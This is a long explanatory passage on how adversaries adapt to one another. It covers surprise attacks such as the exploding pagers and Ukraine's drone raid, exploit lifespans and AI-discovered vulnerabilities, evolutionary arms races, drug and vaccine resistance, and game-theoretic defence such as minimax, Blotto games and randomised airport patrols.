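Israel had reportedly meant to save the pagers for the start of a full-scale war. American officials told reporters that Israel acted early because it feared Hezbollah was about to find the explosives. In the model's terms, persistence had suddenly fallen, so a smaller stake was enough to justify using the pagers. The walkie-talkies had gone undetected for much longer. According to two retired Israeli agents, Hezbollah had bought them about ten years earlier, but once the pagers exploded it was bound to start taking its other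 devices apart.

Hezbollah stopped trusting its equipment and turned to couriers and wired telephones. Iran's Revolutionary Guards, its main backers, told their own members to stop using communication devices while the devices were inspected, and airlines banned pagers and walkie-talkies on flights from Beirut. These were sensible responses to exploding pagers but gave little protection against other methods. On 20 September an Israeli air strike killed senior commanders meeting in a Beirut basement. They may have met in person because they could no longer confer at a distance. A week later another strike killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah. In November 2025, more than a year after the pagers exploded, Israel was still able to find and kill the group's chief of staff.

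Ukraine took 18 months to prepare its surprise attack of 1 June 2025. Its security service hid 117 drones under the roofs of wooden cabins, had lorries carry them close to Russian air bases, and opened the roofs by remote control. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and destroyed perhaps 10 of them. Russia no longer builds most of the types it lost, so any countermeasures it adopted afterwards could not replace those aircraft.

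Russia began searching lorries, moved bombers to more distant bases and built more aircraft shelters. It still launched missiles from its remaining bombers within the week. The searches are the weakest of these countermeasures because Russia has too many lorries to keep inspecting them all. Moving the bombers is more reliable because it works even if Ukraine finds another way to deliver drones, but the crews have to fly further on every mission.

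Twelve days after Ukraine's raid, Israeli agents used drones they had smuggled into Iran to attack missile launchers and air defences there. Ukraine's method was already widely known, but Iran either didn't apply the lesson to itself or couldn't find the drones in time, so the method worked again on a different country.

### How long software flaws stay secret

Software flaws give a better idea of how long unused secrets last, because researchers can study many at once. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker has not yet fixed, and an exploit is a program that takes advantage of a flaw. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 exploits that a private research group had collected between 2002 and 2016. They estimated that an exploit lasted an average of 6.9 years after the flaw was discovered. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and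 a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the underlying flaws.

That last figure implies an annual persistence of about 0.94. The early losses were heavier, and losing a quarter of the flaws in 18 months implies one of about 0.83. Both are far above 0.36, the level at which it becomes better to stop waiting in the worked example.

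In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Logan Brown of the exploit company Exodus estimates a shorter average life, closer to one year, with a maximum of three. At constant risk, an average life of one year would mean a persistence of about 0.37, almost exactly the point at which waiting and immediate use are equally good. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that the RAND sample was small and that Ablon and Bogart counted only flaws that became public. Foreign intelligence services might have found others and kept them secret.

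Exploits can also keep working after they are first used. Axelrod and Iliev cite an average duration of 312 days for attacks that used zero-days, whereas the Germans knew about the foil on the first night.

A government can also keep replacing the exploits it loses. Tierney, Wilson and colleagues estimated in *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons* that the Marines would have to spend between $125 million and $375 million to keep at least five cyber weapons working for five years, replacing exploits as they expired. That is $5 million to $15 million a year for each working weapon, which a large state can easily afford.

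### What AI changed in 2026

These estimates come from a time when people did most of the searching. In 2026 Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. VentureBeat reports that Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, had found more bugs in a few weeks than in his whole life before. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes an August industry letter whose signatories expected AI to carry out more attacks, and more complicated ones, in the months ahead. They also thought it was giving defenders new ways to fix old weaknesses.

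Axelrod and Iliev worked out the effects of more searching in 2014, with a growing market in exploits in mind. Others become more likely to find any given flaw, so its persistence falls and its owner has reason to use it sooner and on smaller targets. Defenders could therefore face more attacks for a while because their software is improving. But AI also makes it easier to find replacements, so an attacker's stock may not shrink even if every flaw in it expires sooner. Flaws can also stay dangerous after someone else finds them. In one study that Axelrod and Iliev cite, about 30 per cent of disclosed flaws still had no patch a month later.

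A more serious case followed in December. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, so fixing bugs in software would not remove them. The companies told the US government first. They said that newer standards, designed to resist quantum computers, did not share the weaknesses, and that they would move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

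In July, by contrast, Anthropic had openly described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, so an adversary could do little with them.

Announcing that a weakness exists, without saying how to exploit it, tells defenders that they have to move quickly. It also tells a rival laboratory that a search is likely to succeed, which could justify spending far more on it. In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) describe the difficulty of warning the public without helping adversaries or causing panic, in a week when cryptocurrency prices had already plunged.

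The case for the announcement depends on how long the secret would have lasted anyway. Two companies made such discoveries within months of each other, which suggests that the secret would not have lasted long, though they have not said whether they found the same weaknesses. If a hostile government was likely to find such weaknesses soon, silence would have gained little and deprived defenders of months of preparation. Even a quick move to new standards will not protect encrypted messages that someone recorded years ago, if the weaknesses make it possible to read them.

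### Why victims are surprised again

Surprise attacks keep succeeding, sometimes against the same country, even though each one gives its victim a strong reason to prepare. In his 1978 article *Analysis, War, and Decision*, the political scientist Richard Betts argued that governments usually have some warning but misjudge it, and that no reform can abolish such failures because each remedy creates new problems. For instance, a government that reacts to every ambiguous sign will have many false alarms and learn to ignore warnings.

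Suppose an enemy attacks in one week out of 500. A warning sign appears before 90 per cent of attacks, but also in 10 per cent of quiet weeks. Over 500 weeks the government will see the sign about 51 times, and at most one of those will precede an attack. Someone who always dismisses the sign will be right about 98 per cent of the time.

Israel faced this problem before Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October 1973. Egypt had held military exercises near the Suez Canal for years, and RIEAS, a research institute in Athens, argues that Israeli analysts should have questioned whether that autumn's were routine. Israel had called up some reservists that spring, at considerable expense, for an attack that didn't come. Its intelligence service also believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had the aircraft or missiles to strike deep inside Israel. Segal, Ahn and Jalota (2012) argue in *The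 Yom Kippur War* that American and Israeli leaders failed to foresee a limited war because they had ruled out a total one.

Chaim Bar-Lev, a former Israeli chief of staff, distinguished surprise in method, place and time, and thought the Arab armies had achieved only surprise in time. Shlaim (1976), in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, says they arguably achieved all three. The surprise in method was the shortest-lived. Egyptian infantry destroyed many Israeli tanks with guided missiles in the first days, but the crews soon learned to watch for a launch, keep moving and fire at the missile's operator, who had to steer it all the way to the target.

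No similar drill exists for a mistaken belief about what an enemy wants. The shock of 1973 spurred academic study of intelligence, according to a Military Strategy Magazine article on the scholar Michael Handel, and few governments had more reason than Israel's to learn from it. Yet on 7 October 2023 Hamas broke through the fence around Gaza, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan for a very similar attack more than a year earlier, but officers had judged it beyond the group's abilities. They also believed that Hamas was deterred and preferred to avoid a major war. Hamas used new methods, including small drones to knock out the fence's cameras and remote-controlled guns, but Israel's misjudgement closely resembled the one it had made in 1973.

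An attacker can therefore surprise the same victim repeatedly if it keeps finding new methods and the victim keeps misreading its intentions, but it won't necessarily win. In 1973 Israeli troops crossed the Suez Canal within ten days of the Egyptian attack, and by the end of the fighting they had surrounded an Egyptian army. Egypt still got the Sinai back through a 1979 treaty with Israel.

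## What do evolutionary arms races show about keeping up?

Armies and governments can try to predict what an enemy will do next, but most living things adapt to their enemies without understanding them. Some individuals survive a predator or parasite better than others, and the survivors leave more offspring. Biologists call it coevolution when two populations shape each other in this way. Worms and bacteria breed so quickly that researchers can follow them for dozens of generations and repeat the contest with one side prevented from adapting, which nobody can do with a war.

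### The Red Queen hypothesis

In 1973 Leigh Van Valen, a biologist at the University of Chicago, announced what he called a new evolutionary law. Several leading journals had rejected the paper, according to Solé (2022), in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen’s “A New Evolutionary Law” (1973)*, so Van Valen founded a journal and published it there. He had collected the lifespans of 25,000 groups of related organisms, as Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution* describes, and counted how many survived to each age. The survivors followed the curve

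N(t) = N₀e^(−λt)

Here N₀ is the number of groups at the start, N(t) is the number left after time t, and λ is the risk of extinction per unit of time. If λ is 0.1 per million years, 1,000 groups shrink to about 905 after one million years and 368 after ten million. Surprisingly, λ stayed the same as the groups aged, so a group that had already lasted 50 million years was apparently no safer than a new one. When λ is constant, the survival curve is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion* explains that the curve would flatten with age if older groups were safer.

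This is odd if natural selection keeps improving each species. Van Valen's explanation was that a species' enemies and competitors improve too, so it has to go on evolving just to hold its position. He named the idea after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that it takes all the running you can do to stay in the same place. (Neil Johnson and his co-authors borrowed the name for their model of the race between insurgents and soldiers.)

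The fossil evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues note in *Running with the Red Queen* (2014) that other researchers have questioned the evidence for a constant extinction rate. Even a constant rate would not show that enemies caused the extinctions, because random disasters would also produce one. Solé describes a rival view, the Court Jester model, in which climate and geology drive most change over long periods, while coevolution matters more over short ones.

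The hypothesis is also about averages. A species could pull well ahead of one enemy and still face the same risk of extinction, because it has many others. Biologists have to study specific pairs of opponents to find out whether one side can stay ahead of the other.

### Running for life or for dinner

In *Arms races between and within species* (1979), Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued that the side under stronger selection may out-evolve the other. Under the life-dinner principle, a rabbit that loses a race with a fox dies, while a fox that loses only misses a meal. Slow rabbits should therefore disappear faster than slow foxes, and rabbits should stay ahead.

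Dawkins later pointed out an effect in the other direction, the rare-enemy principle. Every cuckoo has to fool a host as a chick, but many small birds never meet a cuckoo, so selection on the hosts can be weak. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, combine both principles in one mathematical model. If animals that live longer leave proportionally more offspring, as the model assumes, the strength of selection on each species is proportional to the share of its deaths that the contest causes. If foxes cause 10 per cent of rabbit deaths and failed hunting causes 30 per cent of fox deaths, selection is three times as strong on the foxes, even though each chase matters more to the rabbit. Prey usually outnumber predators, often by a lot, so the rare-enemy principle can easily have the larger effect.

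In a second model, McLean and colleagues let the running speeds of both species evolve. Often both kept getting faster while the gap between them settled at a fixed size, so one species stayed ahead even though the other responded to each gain in speed. The predators might catch their prey in, say, 70 per cent of chases indefinitely. The model leaves out the disadvantages of being fast, which in nature would eventually slow both species down.

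In the same model, when one species is far ahead, selection weakens on the slower species as well as on the faster one. If every fox is much quicker than any rabbit, a rabbit slightly quicker than its neighbours still gets caught, so its small improvement doesn't help it survive. An opponent that adapts by trial and error needs some of its trials to do better than others, and a large enough lead can remove those differences.

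### How the races end

Dawkins and Krebs listed several ways an arms race can turn out. One side may drive the other to extinction. One side may reach its best possible design and prevent the other from reaching its own. Both may settle into a stable arrangement, as flowers and bees have. Or the two sides may cycle endlessly.

Escalation usually stops because its drawbacks increase. Brockhurst and colleagues describe an experiment with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a virus that infects it. At first the bacteria came to resist more kinds of virus, and the viruses came to infect more kinds of bacteria. But broad resistance slowed the bacteria's growth, and this burden accumulated. Specialised types then began to replace one another, without the bacteria becoming more resistant overall or the viruses more infectious. In soil, where nutrients are scarce and resistance is a greater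 burden, this turnover began immediately, without any escalation first.

This turnover resembles the choice among the three bridges. A parasite does best by infecting the most common type of host, which makes that type less common and gives a rarer one an advantage. As the rarer type becomes common, the parasite population shifts towards it, and an old defence can become useful again once few parasites can beat it.

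### Reviving old enemies

The mud of a pond near Leuven, Belgium, preserved a record of such an arms race. Water fleas of the species *Daphnia magna* lived there with a bacterium, *Pasteuria ramosa*, that infects and sterilises them. Both leave dormant stages that can survive in the mud for decades. In *Host–parasite ‘Red Queen’ dynamics archived in pond sediment* (2007), Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues cut two cores of mud into layers two centimetres thick. Each layer covered two to four years, and the oldest was up to 39 years old. They hatched water fleas from the layers and exposed them to parasites from the same layer, the one below and the one above.

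| Where the parasites came from | Average share of water fleas infected |
|---|---|
| Layer below (the hosts' past) | 55% |
| Same layer | 65% |
| Layer above (the hosts' future) | 57% |

Parasites from the past did worse because they had not yet adapted to these water fleas. More surprisingly, parasites from the future also did worse, because they had adapted to later water fleas and lost some of their ability to infect earlier ones. The extra years of evolution had therefore not made them better parasites in general.

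The differences are modest, and the overall effect was at the edge of statistical significance. The effect was clear in the first core, from which Decaestecker and colleagues took three parasite samples per layer, but was not consistent in the second, from which they took only one per layer. Their computer model also suggests that thicker layers would have averaged the pattern away.

As expected under the Red Queen hypothesis, infectivity showed no trend over the decades. But parasites from newer layers produced more spores and reduced their hosts' fertility more. The water fleas had kept up in avoiding infection but not in withstanding its effects. Someone measuring only the infection rate would have concluded that neither side was gaining.

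### Worms that could not vary

Most *Caenorhabditis elegans*, worms about a millimetre long, are hermaphrodites that can either fertilise themselves or outcross, which means mating with a male. Self-fertilisation takes fewer resources because a population doesn't have to produce males. Outcrossing produces more varied offspring because it mixes the genes of two parents.

Morran, Schmidt and colleagues (2011) used this worm to test whether coevolving enemies make outcrossing worthwhile despite its drawbacks. Some populations could only self-fertilise, some could only outcross, and some could do either. The researchers exposed the worms to *Serratia marcescens*, a bacterium that kills them, for up to 30 generations. In one treatment, the bacteria came from the same unchanged stock every time. In another, they took bacteria from worms that had died quickly and used them to infect the next generation,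 so that the bacteria could adapt too. A control group encountered only dead bacteria.

When the bacteria could adapt, all the populations that could only self-fertilise died out within 20 generations. The outcrossing populations survived. In the populations that could do either, outcrossing rose from around 20 per cent to more than 70 per cent and stayed high. With unchanging bacteria, outcrossing rose at first but the increase didn't last, and according to the review *Experimental Evolution with Caenorhabditis Nematodes* these populations lost their males. Once the worms had adapted to bacteria that didn't change, the benefits of variety no longer outweighed the disadvantages of outcrossing.

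*Temporal dynamics of outcrossing and host mortality rates in host-pathogen experimental coevolution* reports that death rates in the surviving worm populations, which could reproduce by self-fertilization or outcrossing, rose for about ten generations while outcrossing was still uncommon, and then fell. A population that was doing badly at generation ten was therefore about to recover. However, the experiment used a very dangerous bacterium, and later work by Slowinski, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *High parasite virulence necessary for the maintenance of host outcrossing*, indicates that milder parasites do not maintain outcrossing.

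### Drug resistance

Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics without foresight. In 1952 Joshua and Esther Lederberg showed this by pressing velvet onto a dish of bacteria and using it to stamp copies of the colonies onto other dishes, some containing streptomycin. The survivors appeared in the same places each time, so the Lederbergs could trace them to colonies on the original dish that had never been exposed to the drug. Those colonies were already resistant, and the drug had only killed their competitors.

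The time between an antibiotic's introduction and the first reports of resistance varies widely. British doctors began using methicillin around 1960, and a British laboratory reported resistant bacteria in 1961. Vancomycin came into use in the United States in 1958, but doctors didn't report resistant enterococci, a common cause of hospital infections, until about three decades later. Doctors used vancomycin sparingly for much of that time, and bacteria need several genes working together to resist it.

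In the largest study of deaths from antibiotic resistance, published in *The Lancet* in 2024, a global research group estimated that resistance directly caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021. These people would have lived if their infections had responded to the drugs. Another 3.57 million died of resistant infections that might have killed them anyway. The group expects the direct toll to reach 1.91 million a year by 2050. In 2025 the World Health Organization (WHO) reported that about one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections worldwide in 2023 was resistant to antibiotics.

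These figures show how much effectiveness individual drugs have lost, compared with a world in which every drug still worked. Medicine is still far ahead of where it would be without antibiotics. Deaths related to resistance fell by more than half among children under five between 1990 and 2021, largely because vaccines, clean water and better care prevented many infections. Resistance-related deaths among people over 70 rose by more than 80 per cent over the same period.

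### Blocking several escape routes at once

Doctors can make resistance much less likely by giving two drugs together. Suppose one bacterial cell in 10⁸ happens to resist drug A, and one in 10⁸ happens to resist drug B, independently. A patient carries 10¹² cells. The expected numbers of resistant cells are:

| Drugs a cell resists | Chance per cell | Expected cells in the patient |
|---|---|---|
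| One particular drug | 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 |
| Both | 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.0001 |

Drug A alone leaves 10,000 surviving cells, which can multiply until the patient is as ill as before. With both drugs together, the chance that even one cell survives is only 1 in 10,000.

The timing matters as much as the number of drugs. A and B would almost certainly work if given together. But if the doctor gives A first and switches to B only after A has failed, the patient again has 10¹² cells, all now resistant to A. About 10,000 of them will also resist B, so B will fail too.

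HIV treatment went through both stages. The first drug, AZT, came into use in 1987, and within two years researchers found resistant virus in patients who had taken it for six months or more. An untreated patient can produce around 10 billion virus particles a day, and a given change to one letter of the virus's genetic code appears in very roughly one copy in 100,000. At those rates, about 100,000 particles a day carry any given change, and about one a day carries any given pair of changes. A particle with three given changes would appear about once in 270 years. From 1996 doctors combined three drugs, and the American death rate from HIV fell by 47 per cent between 1996 and 1997. A suppressed virus also copies itself far less, which gives it fewer chances to change.

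The multiplication works only if resistance to each drug arises independently. Some bacteria have pumps that push out several drugs at once. If one cell in 10¹⁰ had a pump that removed both A and B, the patient would carry 100 cells that resist both. Combinations also fail when patients stop taking one drug, or when one drug doesn't reach part of the body, because some of the microbes then face only the other. In 2023, about 400,000 people developed tuberculosis resistant to rifampicin, the main drug, even though combination treatment has been used for tuberculosis longer than for HIV.

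### Why vaccines last longer

Most vaccines have kept working far longer than most drugs. The measles vaccine dates from the 1960s and still protects people well. In 2017, David Kennedy and Andrew Read, then both at Pennsylvania State University, attributed the difference to two features of vaccines.

One difference between drugs and vaccines is timing. Doctors usually prescribe a drug when the patient is already ill and carries an enormous number of microbes, whereas a vaccinated person's immune system starts fighting an infection while it is still small. If 100 particles start the infection and one in 100 million could evade the vaccine, the chance that any of the 100 can is about one in a million. Acting early also leaves fewer infected people in whom new variants could arise.

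The other feature is that a vaccine usually prompts the immune system to attack many parts of the microbe, so it works like a combination of drugs. People's immune systems also differ in which parts they attack, so a variant that evades one person's immune system may fail against another's.

Some vaccines lack these features. The early childhood vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis, covered seven of more than 90 types, and other types became more common as those seven declined. In 2018 Kennedy and Read reviewed six cases in which microbes appeared to have evolved resistance to a vaccine, and found that the health benefits of vaccination had largely lasted.

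Smallpox never escaped its vaccine in about 180 years. The vaccine was a live, related virus that produced immunity to many proteins it shared with smallpox. Smallpox also copied its genetic material quite accurately, so it changed slowly. Because it infected only humans and nearly always caused a visible rash, health workers could find each case and vaccinate the people nearby. Vaccination eradicated the disease, with the last natural case in Somalia in 1977, so no one can say how the virus might have evolved in another 180 years.

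### Predicting influenza

Influenza often escapes its vaccines. Protective antibodies mostly bind to the tip of haemagglutinin, a protein on the virus's surface, and a few changes there can be enough to evade them. Manufacturers need months to make the vaccine, so the WHO recommends strains in February for the northern flu season that starts in autumn. Its advisers have to guess which of the viruses already circulating will be common by then.

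Computer models can now help choose flu vaccine strains. In 2025 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published VaxSeer, which predicts how common each strain will become and how well a vaccine would match it. The team tested it on ten past seasons, using only data from before each one. VaxSeer's choice scored better than the WHO's in nine seasons for H3N2 and at least as well in six for H1N1. The scores estimate how well a vaccine would have matched the viruses that later circulated, not how many people it would have kept out of hospital. The WHO also has to choose a strain that manufacturers can grow, which may explain a few of its poorer choices.

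The February forecast behind the WHO's recommendation for the 2025–26 flu vaccine missed subclade K, a branch of H3N2 with seven changes in haemagglutinin. Subclade K spread widely after the recommendation and was dominant in several countries by the autumn. In early British data, the vaccine was still 70 to 75 per cent effective at preventing the need for hospital care in children, but only 30 to 40 per cent effective in adults.

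One solution is to forecast less far ahead. In 2025, John Huddleston and Trevor Bedford of the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center calculated that forecasting H3N2 6 months before the season instead of 12 reduced the average error by about a quarter, and forecasting 3 months before reduced it by about half. Manufacturers can produce messenger RNA vaccines faster, which could make the shorter intervals practical. Better prediction and faster response can therefore partly substitute for each other, and for influenza, faster response may be easier to achieve.

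### Where the comparison with human opponents fails

Using several drugs at once works so well against microbes because they can't plan. A bacterium that resists drug A but not drug B dies, and its resistance to A is lost. It needs both resistances at the same time, so the difficulty multiplies. An engineer who finds a way past a jammer but not past the armour keeps the first solution and works on the second, so the difficulty only adds up. If each takes six months, one team needs a year for both, and two teams need six months. A planner who uses several new weapons at once should therefore expect much less protection against people than a doctor gets against tuberculosis, unless the weapons also stop the opponent from learning which of them did the damage.

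People also learn from one another. Bacteria also share solutions, by passing resistance genes between species on small loops of DNA, but they can only pass on genes that already exist. By contrast, the Ukrainian engineers who copied Russia's fibre-optic drone could have improved the design before building it. Human rivals can also agree to end a race, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for a time with missile defences.

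Microbes have a large advantage over people because they can recover from enormous losses. A population that a drug cuts from 10¹² cells to 10,000 can return to full size in about 27 doublings, which can take less than a day in a laboratory. An army that lost the same proportion of its soldiers would no longer exist. Human opponents need far fewer failures to find a countermeasure, but they have to survive the first attack in much better condition.

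## Can a planner allow for the opponent's replies in advance?

Unlike bacteria, a general can think about the enemy's reply before choosing a plan. But the enemy can do the same, which is why the fugitive could not settle on any of the three bridges. The mathematician John von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, showed that in two-sided games where one side's gain is always the other's loss, each side can guarantee itself a minimum average result, whatever the other does, by choosing at random with the right odds.

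Some games don't need randomness. Haywood (1954), in *Military Decision and Game Theory*, analysed two decisions from the Second World War, including one by the American general George Kenney in early 1943. Kenney's aircraft were searching for a Japanese convoy that could pass north or south of the island of New Britain. The numbers are the days of bombing he could expect:

| | Convoy goes north | Convoy goes south |
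|---|---|---|
| Kenney searches north | 2 | 2 |
| Kenney searches south | 1 | 3 |

A best reply is the choice that does best against a given choice by the opponent. Searching north was Kenney's best reply to a northern route, and the northern route was a best reply to a northern search, so neither side could gain by changing its plan alone. Both did go north. American doctrine told commanders to plan against what the enemy was able to do, and Haywood saw that this resembled von Neumann's approach. Ravid (1990), in *Military Decision, Game Theory and Intelligence*, returned to Haywood's history in light of facts that came out long afterwards. Allied codebreaking, which was still secret in 1954, could let a commander read the enemy's orders instead of guessing at them.

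### The two roads

Luttwak's choice between a good road and a bad one can be harder. Suppose the defender can guard only one road, and the attacker's chance of success is as follows:

| | Defender guards the good road | Defender guards the bad road |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker takes the good road | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Attacker takes the bad road | 0.6 | 0.1 |

As at the bridges, neither side has a choice that stays best once the other expects it. An attacker who commits to one road can guarantee only 0.2, and a defender who commits to one road can guarantee only that the attacker gets no more than 0.6.

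Now let the attacker take the good road with probability p. The chance of success is

0.2p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 − 0.4p if the defender guards the good road, and

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p if the defender guards the bad road.

As p rises, the first figure falls and the second rises, so the lower of the two is highest where they are equal, at p = 5/12. The attacker should therefore take the bad road 7 times in 12, and will succeed about 43 per cent of the time whichever road the defender guards.

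The defender can make the same calculation. If he guards the good road with probability q, the attacker succeeds with probability 0.9 − 0.7q on the good road and 0.1 + 0.5q on the bad one. Both probabilities are about 0.43 when q = 2/3.

A choice made at random with fixed probabilities, like these, is a mixed strategy. The number on which the two guarantees meet is the value of the game, the average result each side can secure whatever the other does. Von Neumann's minimax theorem says that the guarantees meet in every such game with a finite number of options:

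max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y)

Here x and y are the two sides' mixed strategies and u is the attacker's average result. *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory* (Forgó, 2004) recounts that the French mathematician Émile Borel had tried and failed to prove this, and doubted that it was true.

The defender can carry out his strategy by rolling a die, guarding the good road on a 1 to 4 and the bad road on a 5 or 6. As long as he keeps the roll secret, no attacker can average more than 0.43, however intelligent he is and even if he knows the exact odds. Being able to predict the defender's character and training doesn't help the attacker, because the choice of road depends only on the roll. Weisiger's argument about AI on the battlefield also uses mixed strategies.

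A defender who always guards the good road concedes 0.6. The exploitability of a strategy is how much more it concedes to the opponent's best reply than the value of the game, so here it is about 0.17. Choosing a road by coin toss would still concede 0.55. Intelligence helps find such errors, but exploiting them is risky, because an attacker who takes the bad road every time succeeds only 10 per cent of the time once the defender notices and guards it.

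Some people play such games well. In Forgó's invented example of a football penalty, the kicker should aim left and right about 42 per cent of the time each and down the middle the other 17. In 2003 the economist Ignacio Palacios-Huerta examined more than 1,000 real penalties by professionals, who had practised this same small game for years. He found that their success rates were about the same whichever side they chose, as the theorem predicts.

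### Learning the right odds

A defender can also get close to the right odds by trial and error. *Learning and Collusion in Multi-unit Auctions* (2023) describes a simple rule for this, called Hedge. The defender gives each option a weight and chooses at random in proportion to the weights. After each round he works out what he would have lost with each option, and multiplies that option's weight by e^(−η × loss). The learning rate, η, controls how quickly the weights change.

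Suppose the defender has been guarding only the good road, and the attacker, used to this, takes the bad road every time. The defender now adopts the rule, starting with equal weights and setting η to 0.235, which suits a contest of 100 rounds. He counts the attacker's chance of success as his loss. After 10 attacks he guards the bad road 76 per cent of the time, and the attacker's chance of success has fallen from 0.35 to 0.22. After 20 attacks he guards it 91 per cent of the time, and the attacker's chance is down to 0.14.

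The rule comes with a guarantee. With N options, T rounds and losses between 0 and 1, the defender's expected total loss exceeds that of the best fixed option by at most

√((T/2) ln N)

as *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates from a textbook by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi. For 10 options, this gives:

| Rounds | Largest average shortfall per round |
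|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.034 |
| 10,000 | 0.011 |

A defender who doesn't know how long the contest will last can gradually lower the learning rate. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (2010) proves a limit of √(T ln N) for that case, which is 0.048 per round over 1,000 rounds.

Together with the minimax theorem, this limits what any attacker can achieve. However the attacker divides its attacks among the targets over 1,000 rounds, at least one fixed defence would have held it to the value of the game or less. The learner does almost as well as that defence, so on average it concedes at most 0.034 more than the value. This is true even if the attacker is far more intelligent and knows the learner's rule. With a million options, the limit on this excess over 1,000 rounds rises only to 0.083.

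The guarantee is much weaker in a short contest. After 10 rounds, a possible shortfall of 0.34 is large enough to lose most wars, and a defender destroyed by the first attack learns nothing. The defender also needs to know how much he would have lost with the options he didn't use. If he sees only the result of his own choice, he learns more slowly.

### What extra forces are worth

The value of a game can favor one side, and better equipment can change it. Suppose the attacker buys vehicles that raise the chance of success on an unguarded bad road from 0.6 to 0.8. The value rises from 0.43 to 0.50. Yet the attacker should now take the bad road less often, half the time instead of 7 times in 12, because the defender has more reason to guard it.

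Colonel Blotto games isolate the effect of numbers. Two commanders divide their forces among several battlefields without seeing each other's choice, and the larger force on each battlefield wins it. If a commander with 12 battalions puts 4 on each of three battlefields, an enemy who also has 12 can put 6 on each of two and win both. Any other fixed division has a similar weakness, so the commanders have to randomise.

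Borel solved a version with equal forces and three battlefields in 1921, but the general solution for unequal forces on three or more equal battlefields came only in 2006, from the economist Brian Roberson. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, review this work. If the weaker side has X units and the stronger Y, and there are at least 2Y/X equally valuable battlefields, the weaker side wins an average share of

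X/(2Y)

If both sides play perfectly, a side with half its opponent's forces wins a quarter of the battlefields, and one with a tenth wins a twentieth. The weaker side can't improve on these results by changing its plan.

Knowing more than the enemy helps, but it doesn't always make up for being weaker. *Characterizing the interplay between information and strength in Blotto games* (2019) models a contest in which the weaker side knows what each battlefield is worth, while the stronger side knows only the probabilities of the possible values. With two battlefields, the weaker side can use its extra knowledge to narrow the gap but never comes out ahead on average.

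The rules for winning can matter more than either forces or knowledge. Paarporn and Marden also describe a contest in which the defender must protect every one of n weak points and the attacker needs to break through at only one. When the defender has less than n times the attacker's resources, the chance of keeping everything safe is

X/(2nY)

where X is now the defender's resources and Y the attacker's. With 10 weak points and equal resources, that is 5 per cent. Raising it to 50 per cent takes 10 times the attacker's resources, and raising it to 90 per cent takes 50 times. The American forces who had to fit a jammer to every vehicle in Iraq were in a similar position. The attacker's best plan is very simple: choose one weak point at random and put everything into it.

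Over a longer period, a more intelligent side might build larger forces or redesign a network to have fewer weak points. Its advantage would then come from changing the game between rounds, because it could not get more than the existing game's value by playing it.

### Random patrols

In August 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to decide where to put checkpoints and dog patrols. Before then, according to *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010), they had rotated their checkpoints with some random changes but never put one in the same place two days running. Anyone watching the airport could therefore rule out one road for the following day.

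The program treats the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one side moves first and the other sees that move before responding. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) explains that the defender chooses the best odds of guarding each target, assuming the attacker will learn those odds and then pick the best target. The attacker does not learn which targets are guarded on a given day. In one example from Jain and colleagues, an attacker gains 30 by striking an unguarded target and loses 10 by striking a guarded one. If staying at home is worth 0, guarding the target slightly more than 75 per cent of the time is enough to give an attack a negative expected value.

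In simulations, three dog teams using the program's odds protected the airport better than six teams spread evenly at random, because the program sent them to the most valuable targets more often. But the simulated attackers behaved as the program assumed. The field data are less clear. Checkpoints found 30 drug offences in 2008, compared with 4 in an earlier 15-month period, but the number of checkpoints also varied, and people carrying drugs may not have studied the patrols.

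The Los Angeles rail system allowed a better test, because fare dodgers are far more common than terrorists. *AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020) reports that, over 21 days in 2013, patrols planned with game theory caught significantly more fare dodgers than ordinary patrols did. According to *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016), defenders in field experiments did better still when their model allowed for opponents who are not perfectly rational. A defender who uses minimax is protected against the best possible opponent but can miss gains against an ordinary one.

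### When the attacker can look first

An attacker who could see which of the two roads was guarded would always take the other. The defender would then do best to guard the good road every time, and the attacker would succeed 60 per cent of the time instead of 43. The attacker therefore gains much more by learning the result of the die roll than by any amount of reasoning about it.

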